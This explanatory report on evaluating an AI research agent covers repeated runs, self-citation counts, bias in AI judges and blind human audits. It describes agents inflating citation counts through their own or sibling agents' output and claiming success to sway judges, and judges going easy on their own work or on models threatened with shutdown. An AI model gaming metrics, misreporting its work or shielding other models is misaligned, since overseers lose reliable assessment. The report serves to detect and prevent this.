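An average over all tasks also lets an agent neglect a small category. Suppose people would accept 92% of the research agent's briefs on ordinary topics but only 50% of those on medical topics, which make up 5% of requests. The overall rate would still be about 90%. Reporting the lowest category score alongside the average reveals the problem and gives developers a reason to fix it.

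*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two scaffolds, and collected 23,392 completed runs. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The table shows success rates for four of the models on tasks that take a person more than half an hour.

| Model | Software | Web research | Documents | Average | Lowest |
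|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.7% | 80.8% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 74.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.3% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77.3% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.1% | 68.2% | 53.5% | 44.6% | 12.1% |

An operator choosing a model for web research would learn little from GLM-4.5 Air's average, because Llama 3.3 70B does better on those tasks despite an average 28 points lower. DeepSeek V3 has the highest average of the four models and Kimi K2.5 has the highest minimum, but the difference between these two is less certain. Each category contains 66 tasks, so a score near 75% has a standard error of roughly three to five points.

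The paper's "reliability rank" orders models by average success on the longest tasks, not by pass^k. Khanal and colleagues also report that the four strongest models' success rates varied much more among longer tasks than among shorter ones, and interpret this as a sign of capability. Most of that increase follows from the drop in average success, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which by itself would raise the variance by a factor of 2.4. The measured increase was a factor of 2.6.

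### What the extra runs cost

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement grows with the square of the precision required. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full benchmark runs per agent, assuming typical variation, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. A one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent, or 36,000 attempts for two agents on 500 tasks. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per attempt, but a long research brief would cost much more.

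More runs do not make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score over *M* randomly chosen tasks, with *N* runs of each, as:

variance = (*τ*² + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*) / *M*

Here *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks. Increasing *N* shrinks only the second term. For the version of the research agent that always succeeds on half its topics and succeeds 20% of the time on the rest, the formula gives these standard errors:

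| Test plan | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 200 topics, one run each | 3.5 points |
| 40 topics, five runs each | 6.6 points |
| 40 topics, unlimited runs | 6.3 points |

Spreading 200 runs over 200 topics gives a more precise average than repeating topics, but one run per topic can't be used to estimate pass^5, the chance that five runs on the same topic all succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, for more than 10,000 runs in all. Even with 20 runs per task, the usual estimate of pass^*k* is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, so the paper reports (*c*/*n*)^*k*, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* runs. This estimate is slightly biased.

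The operator of the research agent could run most topics once and repeat a random sample of 100 four more times. This would add 400 briefs, a fifth of a month's output. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that always, sometimes or never succeed. To compare two versions, the operator can sort the repeated topics the same way and count how many enter or leave the "always" group.

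Small categories make scores noisier, and the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below its category's true pass rate. Suppose the operator divides 200 topics into ten categories of 20, and the agent's true pass rate is 60% in all of them. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 43%. With five categories of 40, the lowest will average about 51%. For the same reason, the best score among many variants is usually too high. Even a perfect score on a small set is uncertain. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* also reports that two agents scored 100% on a set of 19 tasks, with a confidence interval that reached down to 83%.

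The operator should therefore use a few large categories and define them before seeing any scores. About 100 briefs in each would bring the standard error down to five points. If one category still looks weak, the operator can retest it on fresh topics to check whether the weakness is real.

### When the best run is the right measure

A best-case score can make a poor agent look good. Brooker, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, compares this kind of score to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on the right number. Each roll has a 5% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls (pass@100) is 99.4%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives an example from business software, in which a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another. Its best score equalled Claude Opus's, but the model could not repeat it.

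Brooker accepts pass@k where the task is simple, the check is reliable and no person has to deal with the failed attempts. A program that searches for a mathematical proof can meet these conditions, because a proof checker can discard every wrong attempt. But the agent must not be able to tamper with the checker. The cost of each success must also include the failed attempts. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts per success on average.

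The research agent's judge is not a reliable enough check. Suppose the agent writes up to five drafts of a brief on a hard topic, each with a 20% chance of being good, and submits the first one the judge accepts. With a perfect judge, it would deliver a good brief 67% of the time and otherwise nothing. If the judge accepts every good draft but also 10% of bad ones, the agent would deliver a good brief 58% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. With the same imperfect judge but only one draft, it would deliver a bad brief 8% of the time.

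A best-case score is also appropriate when a single success is enough to matter, as in research on AI capabilities or when an operator tests whether someone can get a false brief past the judge. In the operator's test, one success in a hundred attempts reveals a flaw.

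## Excluding the agent's own output and its own judgement

An evaluator can average an agent's runs correctly and still rely on evidence that comes from the agent itself. This can happen with the research agent's briefs in two ways. The agent may cite its own earlier output, or that of its copies, as evidence for its work. The judge may also be the agent's own model, or a closely related one, and grade the briefs more generously than they deserve.

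### How self-citation inflates a count

The research agent can raise its own citation counts by citing its earlier briefs. An operator might require a minimum number of sources in each brief, or treat a brief as useful if later work cites it, because software can count citations without assessing the research. If each of the agent's 2,000 monthly briefs cites five earlier ones, the agent produces 10,000 citations to its own work every month, even if no outside reader has found any of it useful.

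To prevent this, the operator can count only citations that come from a different owner. For a piece of work *i*:

external count of *i* = citations to *i* from every *j* for which owner(*j*) ≠ owner(*i*)

If 40 documents cite a brief and the agent wrote 37 of them, the brief's raw count is 40 and its external count is three.

The same rule applies to the sources a brief lists. Suppose the operator requires at least eight sources, and a brief lists 12, five of which are the agent's earlier briefs. The brief would pass if all 12 counted, but it fails because only seven are external.

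To decide who owns a cited page, the evaluator should compare the page's text with a register of everything the agent has written, stored where the agent can't edit it. This is safer than relying on the name printed on the page, because the agent could publish a brief under another name.

### Who counts as the same owner

If "owner" means only the agent's own account, two copies of the agent can cite each other and both gain. The definition should therefore include every copy of the agent and every other agent that the same operator runs. The table applies wider definitions to the same 12 sources. In this hypothetical case, a second agent under the same operator wrote two of the seven outside sources, and three of the remaining five repeat a single news agency report.

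| What the evaluator counts | Count | Minimum of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every source | 12 | Pass |
| Sources that the agent did not write | 7 | Fail |
| Sources that no agent of the same operator wrote | 5 | Fail |
| Separate origins among those five | 3 | Fail |

Groups of separate owners can also agree to cite each other. If A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, none of them has cited itself or returned a citation. Counting each outside owner once limits what such a group can gain, because 50 citations from one partner count as one. The operator can also treat the whole group as a single owner, but this needs judgement. Specialists in a small field cite each other because they work on the same questions, and a rule that merged everyone with mutual citations would leave them with no external sources.

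Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has dealt with these problems for decades. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues compile a widely used database that ranks highly cited scientists both with and without self-citations. Clarivate, which calculates journal impact factors, withholds them from journals that cite themselves excessively and from groups of journals that cite each other unusually often. Neither practice treats self-citation as misconduct in itself, since scientists have good reason to cite their own earlier work when they build on it.

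### Tracing a claim to its origin

The external count can still include circular sourcing, where apparently independent support for a claim leads back to the claimant. Suppose the research agent takes a weak estimate of a market's size from a blog and puts it in a brief in March. A client copies the figure into a public report in April. In May the agent cites the client's report as evidence for the same figure. The citation counts as external because the client owns the report, but it adds no new evidence.

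Finding this requires following the claim itself:

1. **Open the cited page and find the passage that supports the claim.**
2. **If that page takes the claim from somewhere else, open the earlier source.** Repeat until the trail ends.
3. **Accept the trail only if it ends at a first-hand source.** This could be a dataset, a court ruling, a company's accounts or a report by someone who observed the event.
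4. **Compare the claim with that source, and count each origin once.** A claim gets no credit if its trail leads back to the agent or ends at a page that gives no basis for it.

Comparing a claim with its first-hand source also catches errors that accumulate through copying. If each retelling has a 3% chance of changing a figure, the chance of at least one change after five retellings is about 14%. Tracing every claim would be slow, but the evaluator can pick a few at random after each brief arrives and trace those.

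The agent's earlier work is sometimes the right source. The agent may have carried out a survey or built a dataset that exists nowhere else, or a client may have asked it to update a previous brief. Forbidding the agent to cite this work would hide where the information came from, and could lead it to cite someone who had copied the work. The operator can instead allow these citations but leave them out of the count. If the work contains original data, a person can check that data and approve it as a source.

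Excluding the agent's own output puts the agent at a disadvantage on subjects where little outside work exists. A brief that relies mainly on the agent's own approved survey might be sound and still fail the minimum. Such briefs should go to a person, as should those for which the agent reports too little evidence.

### Checking citations against a collection that people control

Another way to avoid circular checking is to decide in advance which documents can count as evidence. In NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, researchers check an agent's factual claims against a human-chosen collection of reference documents. The agent's earlier output can then support a claim only if a person has added it to the collection.

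The researchers built an open-source research system to test the idea. It takes a question and a set of authoritative documents, assesses every passage for relevance and writes a report with citations. Automated checks, which NIST calls probes, then examine each citation. They use a language model with a strict rubric to answer three questions:

- **Faithfulness:** does the source support the claim?
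- **Completeness:** does the report reflect the source's full message, or only the convenient part?
- **Sufficiency:** is the source strong enough for a claim of this kind?

Each probe returns a verdict and its reasons, which go into a record people can inspect. The sufficiency probe is particularly relevant to circular sourcing, because a client's report might state the market figure exactly as the brief does, and so pass the faithfulness check, yet be too weak as evidence to establish the figure.

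NIST describes the project as early research, and the probes are also judges that can make mistakes. A fixed collection also suits some subjects better than others. The research agent's operator could maintain a collection for recurring topics, such as official statistics, and trace claims on the open web for other topics.

### The agent's own account of its work

An agent can vouch for itself without citing any evidence, simply by saying that it has done the job. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recorded runs of agents that operate a computer. The judges relied far more on the agent's own narrative than on the screenshots, so they tended to accept failed runs as complete when the agent ended by claiming success. Every family of judges had this fault.

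If the agent ends a brief by saying that it has verified every quotation, that statement could have the same effect. The evaluator can remove such statements before the judge reads the brief and ask the judge to find evidence that each part of the task is complete.

### Self-attribution bias

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone else does. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates work more favourably when the conversation makes it look like the model's own. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In a second format, the work appeared in the model's previous message and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same reply.

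The study used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tasks included repairing software, spotting insecure code and assessing the risk of actions such as forwarding confidential emails. The study compared ratings of the same work in different formats, so differences in quality or style could not explain the results.

The project's own tests showed which ratings of software repairs were right. In a new conversation, models distinguished working repairs from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its repair in a follow-up message and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The models mostly overrated repairs that did not work, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

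Other tasks produced larger changes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code they had written after following malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at nine or ten out of ten in a new conversation, but at zero when it had just leaked them itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently help.

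The bias was often weak or absent when a different model had written the work. With repairs by another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats that had caused trouble. An operator who tests a judge on ready-made examples could therefore wrongly conclude that it is also reliable on the agent's own output.

The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This costs slightly more, because the provider has to process the text again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent's longer runs is still unknown.

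### What authorship labels do

In the same experiments, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings under different labels usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of labels on a matter of taste.

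In one experiment, ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200. The models then rated each other's choices on a scale from one to seven. Nobody wrote any stories, so a judge could not recognise a model by its prose.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. But other judges also tended to give high scores to the strongest selectors' choices. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for this and for each judge's strictness, and leaving out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

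The researchers then labelled some choices "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had made them. Choices labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9, and the same choices labelled as another model's scored about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own. The true source had almost no effect on the scores.

These findings are closer to those of Khullar and colleagues than they first appear, because a gap of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is about 7% of its range, while half a point out of ten is 5%. Labels seem to have a small effect, and hiding them has no downside. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a judge would favour its own writing, because it removed the writing.

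### How much self-preference is real

Many earlier studies reported that judges favour their own answers. Some of that preference is legitimate, since a strong model's answer may be better. Researchers therefore began counting how often judges chose their own answer when it was worse than the alternative.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) identified a problem with this method. A judge's own answer is usually worse on questions that are hard for it. If it cannot solve a question, it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes choose its own by guessing.

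They propose a comparison that they call the evaluator quality baseline. It works as follows:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key, a software test or independent models.
2. Record the probability that the judge chooses its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that is also worse than the reference.
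4. Record the probability that the judge chooses this answer, and subtract it from the first probability.

The average difference is the self-preference that remains once the judge's difficulty with the question is taken out:

self-preference = average of [P(chooses own poor answer) − P(chooses another model's poor answer)]

If a judge chooses its own poor answers 40% of the time and other models' poor answers 35% of the time, its self-preference is five percentage points, not 40.

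Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge and task | Chose its own poor answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
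| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. That average includes some judges that favoured other models' answers over their own, which offset the judges that favoured themselves. If each negative result counts as zero, about 15% remains. Several larger models, particularly in the Qwen2.5 family, still showed an excess of 10 to 20 points on some tasks.

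The correction is convincing, although the remaining estimates are rough. Some of the larger models gave few poor answers, so their mathematics results are based on as few as 20 questions. On tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which answer was worse. Two answers that are both worse than the reference may also differ in how persuasive they are.

For an operator, the results suggest that a judge's capability matters more than its independence from the agent. Replacing a capable judge with a weaker, unrelated one could remove a small bias but add a larger number of ordinary mistakes.

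### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour models related to it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models and collecting 9,312 judgements. Each family supplied a judge and a separate model of a different size. The judges compared the separate models' answers in pairs, so no judge graded its own answers.

To test whether judges favour their own model family, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's ratings of different families would mostly measure the quality of the answers. A Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to those of other families by 16 points, while a Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's, but Qwen's answers were the best in the experiment and Yi's were the worst. The figures below are average shares of support, where 50% would mean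 that a judge favoured neither side.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Every model family scored higher when the judge came from the same family, by 6.7 points on average. The gain remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. It is modest, but larger than most gaps between neighbouring models near the top of a public leaderboard, where the median gap was about one point.

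Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Words in those answers were about twice as predictable to them as words in answers from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although the more predictable text may simply be better by the judge's standards. Hiding the author's name would not remove a preference based on familiarity.

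The evidence from other settings is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with images as well as text and found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data from an earlier study of bias towards AI-written text and found no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. If models share a general preference for model-written text, choosing a judge from another family will not correct it.

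### Whether judges protect other models

A judge could also raise scores to protect the model it grades, even an unrelated one. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence in the judges' instructions. They told the judges that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. A neutral version omitted the sentence.

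The judges were often more lenient when the instructions mentioned a consequence. On the two safety benchmarks, they were more lenient than with the neutral version in 46 of the 72 comparisons, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses marked unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points. Averaging their detailed results gives smaller falls, all under three points.

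The judges may have been protecting the graded model, or they may have become more lenient because the stakes were high. These results can't distinguish the two explanations, because a lenient verdict helped the graded model in all three versions. The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3% on borderline responses, occurred when the model stood to be released to the public and faced no threat. A version in which a harsh verdict helped the model could separate the explanations. Under either one, the judge's instructions should not mention what will happen to the agent after a good or bad score.

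### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A new conversation for each judgement | Most self-attribution bias | A preference for familiar text |
| Hidden authorship | The effect of names and labels | Style that the judge may recognise |
| A judge from another family | Preference for related models | Errors common to all families |
| Several judges | Errors peculiar to one judge | Errors that the judges share |
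| Checks that need no judge | Judge bias on the points they cover | Questions that need interpretation |

The first two measures take little effort, so the research agent's operator should always use them. The evaluator should remove the agent's name, the agent's description of how it worked, and any text from the conversation in which the agent wrote the brief.

A judge from a different model family than the agent's is worth choosing if it is about as accurate as one from the same family. The choice matters most when the operator compares agents built on different models, because a judge related to one of them would favour it. When the operator compares two versions of the same agent, a related judge favours both roughly equally, so the difference between their scores changes less. Their pass rates would still be too high, and an agent trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to exploit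 its preferences.

A model's name does not always show which other models it is related to. Awuni and colleagues point to a related problem, preference leakage, which arises when the judge and a model's synthetic training data come from overlapping sources. An operator should therefore find out what the agent was trained on as well as who built it.

Changing the judge also changes the standard. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings classified responses with an average accuracy of 96.5%. But on ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Longer, more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter. If the operator switches judges between two versions of the agent, a change in the pass rate may come entirely from the switch, so the new judge should grade both versions.

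**Several judges** help only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose three judges each pass 10% of bad briefs and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, 2.8% of bad briefs pass. If half of each judge's errors come from briefs that fool all three, 5.8% pass, and if the judges share every error, 10% still pass. *OSReward* found that judges from every model family tend to believe an agent's claim of success, so voting cannot remove that error.

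A panel must not give one family more influence than the others. When it compares two briefs, each judge should see them in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random indecision alone cannot explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time would reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself in 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected if it chose the first answer 88% of the time.

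**Checks that need no judge** avoid these biases. Besides matching quotations to their pages, code can confirm that a link works and that the figures in a table add up. It can also do the external count once the operator has decided who owns what. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for such checks because judges are too easily impressed by tidy presentation. In one of its examples, a judge gave four out of five to code with clear names and helpful comments, while a human expert gave it two. In another, the judge failed an agent for not mentioning a punctuation error, even though the agent had correctly flagged a three-year contractual commitment.

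Simple code cannot decide whether a source supports a claim or whether the claim answers the client's question. The operator still needs a judge for these decisions and should require it to give its reasons before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that a judge that gives the score first tends to invent reasons to justify it.

### Testing a judge for favouritism

An operator can adapt the baseline of Roytburg and colleagues to test whether a particular judge favours the research agent. Suppose people audit 200 of the agent's briefs and reject 80. The operator adds 80 human-rejected briefs on similar topics from unrelated systems, hides the authorship of all 160, and runs the judge on them. If the judge passes 30% of the agent's rejected briefs and 22% of the others, the apparent favouritism is eight percentage points.

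With 80 briefs in each group, the standard error of that difference is about seven points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of eight points with 80% probability would take roughly 470 rejected briefs in each group, or about six months of audits. A small operator can rarely prove that its judge is impartial. Choosing an equally accurate judge from another family usually takes less work than running the test.

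## Drawing a human audit sample and grading it blind

Every check on the judge, including the test for favouritism, depends on human verdicts, and the research agent's operator can afford to have people grade only 200 briefs a month. These briefs, the audit sample, can represent all 2,000 only if the operator picks them at random. The raters must also base their verdicts on the brief alone.

### The procedure

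1. **Fix the outputs.** At the end of the month, the operator freezes the list of all 2,000 briefs, along with the judge's verdict on each. Nobody can then improve a brief after learning that people will grade it. The operator stores the verdicts because a second run of the judge may give different ones. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts. But the judge had graded everything three times, and in two of the 50 cases its runs disagreed. Had the sample contained the other verdict in both cases, agreement would have been 96%.
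2. **Draw at random from all the briefs, including those the judge failed.** The operator does not replace a brief because it is hard to grade. Suppose raters give up on 20 of the 200 and accept 120 of the other 180. The pass rate appears to be 67%, but it is 60% if all 20 are bad.
3. **Keep the selection unpredictable to the agent.** As with the random checks on citations, the operator should generate the seed for the draw only after freezing the list, so that the agent can't take more care over the audited briefs. Keeping a record of the seed lets an inspector repeat the draw and confirm that nobody removed an embarrassing brief.
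4. **Hide the judge's verdict and the author.** In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters knew neither the judge's scores nor which model had produced the work. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that cues about a comment's source bias people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they bias language models' judgements. If every brief comes from the same agent, removing its name hides little, so the operator can mix in some briefs by human researchers and leave them out of the results.
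5. **Shuffle the briefs.** Raters get tired, and their standards change as they gain experience. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that a pool of raters became more accurate at checking facts with practice, improving from 75.1% to 82.7%. If people grade the old version of an agent in March and the new one in June, a change in the raters can look like a change in the agent. Grading both versions in one shuffled pile avoids this.
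6. **Have two people grade a shared part.** For example, both raters grade the same 50 of the 200 briefs without discussing them, which shows how much verdicts depend on who gives them. A third person settles their disagreements, also without seeing the judge's verdict.
7. **Compare the verdicts.** The operator reveals the judge's verdicts only once the human ones are final.

### How a selective audit misleads

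Suppose people would accept 1,200 of the month's 2,000 briefs. The judge passes 1,140 of these and 320 of the 800 they would reject. The audit's findings then depend on which briefs the operator samples.

| Briefs that people grade | Share they accept | What the audit misses |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all briefs | 60% | Nothing systematic |
| Only briefs the judge passed | 78% | Good briefs that the judge failed |
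| Only briefs the judge failed | 11% | Bad briefs that the judge passed |
| Only briefs that clients complained about | Probably very few | Faults that clients did not notice |

Complaints help find particular faults, but they can't show how common faults are. A client is unlikely to complain about an invented quotation that sounds plausible.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem with questions about Indian financial regulation. An earlier audit had used a judge to review only the answers that a strict scoring rule marked wrong, so it could find answers the rule had wrongly rejected but not those it had wrongly accepted. Estimating both kinds of error required a new audit of all 4,128 answers.

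Reviewers who choose what to read introduce a similar bias. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) observes that people with limited time tend to review fluent or important outputs and leave weak or ambiguous ones unread. The operator then collects many confirmed good outputs but few confirmed bad ones, so they can't tell how well the judge detects bad work.

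Zhang and colleagues test a way to repair this bias, though they do not measure its size. They start with pairs of answers for which a person has confirmed which is better. They then compare the judge's choices on other pairs with the confirmed ones and reverse those that resemble them least. With the small model Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 points, depending on the type of question. With Qwen2.5 7B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9. The method assumes that correct choices resemble one another in a measurable way. An operator who can still draw a random sample does not need this assumption.

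**Stratified draws.** A simple random draw may supply fewer briefs of a rare kind than the operator wants. If 5% of briefs are on medical topics, a draw of 200 will contain only about ten. A stratified draw takes a set number at random from each group, but the operator must then weight each group's result by the group's size. Suppose the operator audits 100 briefs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, and people accept 78 of the passed briefs and 11 of the failed ones. Each audited brief represents 14.6 briefs if the judge passed it and 5.4 if the judge failed it.

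| Estimate | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs that people would accept | 45% | 60% |
| Good briefs that the judge passes (sensitivity) | 88% | 95% |
| Bad briefs that the judge fails (specificity) | 80% | 60% |

Without weights, the agent looks worse than it is, and the judge appears to be much better at detecting bad briefs.

### What happens when raters see a machine's answer first

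An operator might show people the judge's verdict and ask whether they agree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to choose which of 20 labels applied to each of 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

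One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text identified as coming from an AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The majority in the group without help chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw the suggestions.

The researchers then used each group's labels as the standard for grading GPT-4. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text.

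The suggestions also made workers agree with one another more often. All five workers chose a suggested label 8% of the time when it wasn't highlighted and 38% of the time when it was. High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they have all seen the same suggestion. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

Labelling these quotations is partly a matter of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Raters in the DeepMind experiment checked factual sentences with known answers, so their accuracy could be measured. They were tested on 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the AI was wrong, raters working alone were right 61.5% of the time. Seeing its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence made them significantly less accurate on those sentences.

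Showing raters only the search results and quotations the AI had found did not have this effect. Their accuracy was 64.0% when the AI was wrong, and rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. The research agent's operator can therefore give raters the cited pages, with the relevant passages marked, as long as it withholds the judge's opinion. The benefit may not last, because the evidence no longer helped once the raters had gained practice. By that point, seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their overall accuracy.

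After a rater has committed to a verdict, comparing it with the judge's reasons can help the operator find faults in the judge or the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own checklist and graded each answer before they saw the automated checklist and grade. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) also reveals a model's labels only after people have chosen their own. For the research agent, the audit should use the rater's original verdict.

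### How many briefs to audit

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers rarely justify the number of human verdicts they collect. For a pass rate, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error *m* is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *n* is the number of audited briefs and *p* is the expected pass rate. With a pass rate of 60%:

| Audited briefs | Margin of error |
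|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 188 | ±7 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 1,024 | ±3 points |

Expert graders for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, took over an hour per comparison. At an hour per brief, the research agent's audit would take 250 hours a month, including the second grading of 50 briefs. An audit of 1,024 briefs would take more than 1,000 hours, so most operators would do better to combine several months of smaller audits, as long as neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

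The estimates of the judge's accuracy are less precise than the estimated pass rate because each uses only part of the sample. If people reject 80 of the 200 briefs, only those 80 can be used to estimate specificity, the share of bad briefs that the judge rejects. An estimate of 60% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 70%.

**Rare faults** need a different calculation. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of briefs, the chance that none of *n* audited briefs contains it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. So if people find no serious fault in 200 briefs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 30 briefs a month. By the same rule, the reviewer who agreed with all 50 verdicts on the AI Act questions could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

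These limits assume that raters notice every serious fault in the sample. If they miss half, the limit for 200 clean briefs doubles to about 3%.

### Reading the audit table

Suppose the research agent's audit gives these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People reject | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The judge and the raters agree on 114 + 48 = 162 briefs, or 81%, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. The raters accept 60% of briefs and the judge accepts 73%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.60 × 0.73 = 43.8% of briefs and both would reject 0.40 × 0.27 = 10.8%, for an expected agreement of 54.6%.

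Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.81 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.58

A kappa of 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means that it is perfect. Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of error:

sensitivity = 114 / 120 = 95%

specificity = 48 / 80 = 60%

The judge therefore passes 40% of the bad briefs. The agreement figure doesn't show this because it averages sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of good and bad briefs: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. If the judge passes a brief, the client who receives it has a 22% chance of getting a bad one (32 of 146).

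As the agent improves, the agreement rate becomes a worse measure of how well the judge catches bad briefs. If only 10% of briefs were bad, the same judge would agree with people 91.5% of the time and still pass 40% of the bad briefs. A judge that passed every brief would agree with people 90% of the time. Its kappa would be zero, so kappa can identify a judge that never rejects anything, but it still combines passing bad briefs and rejecting good ones into one number.

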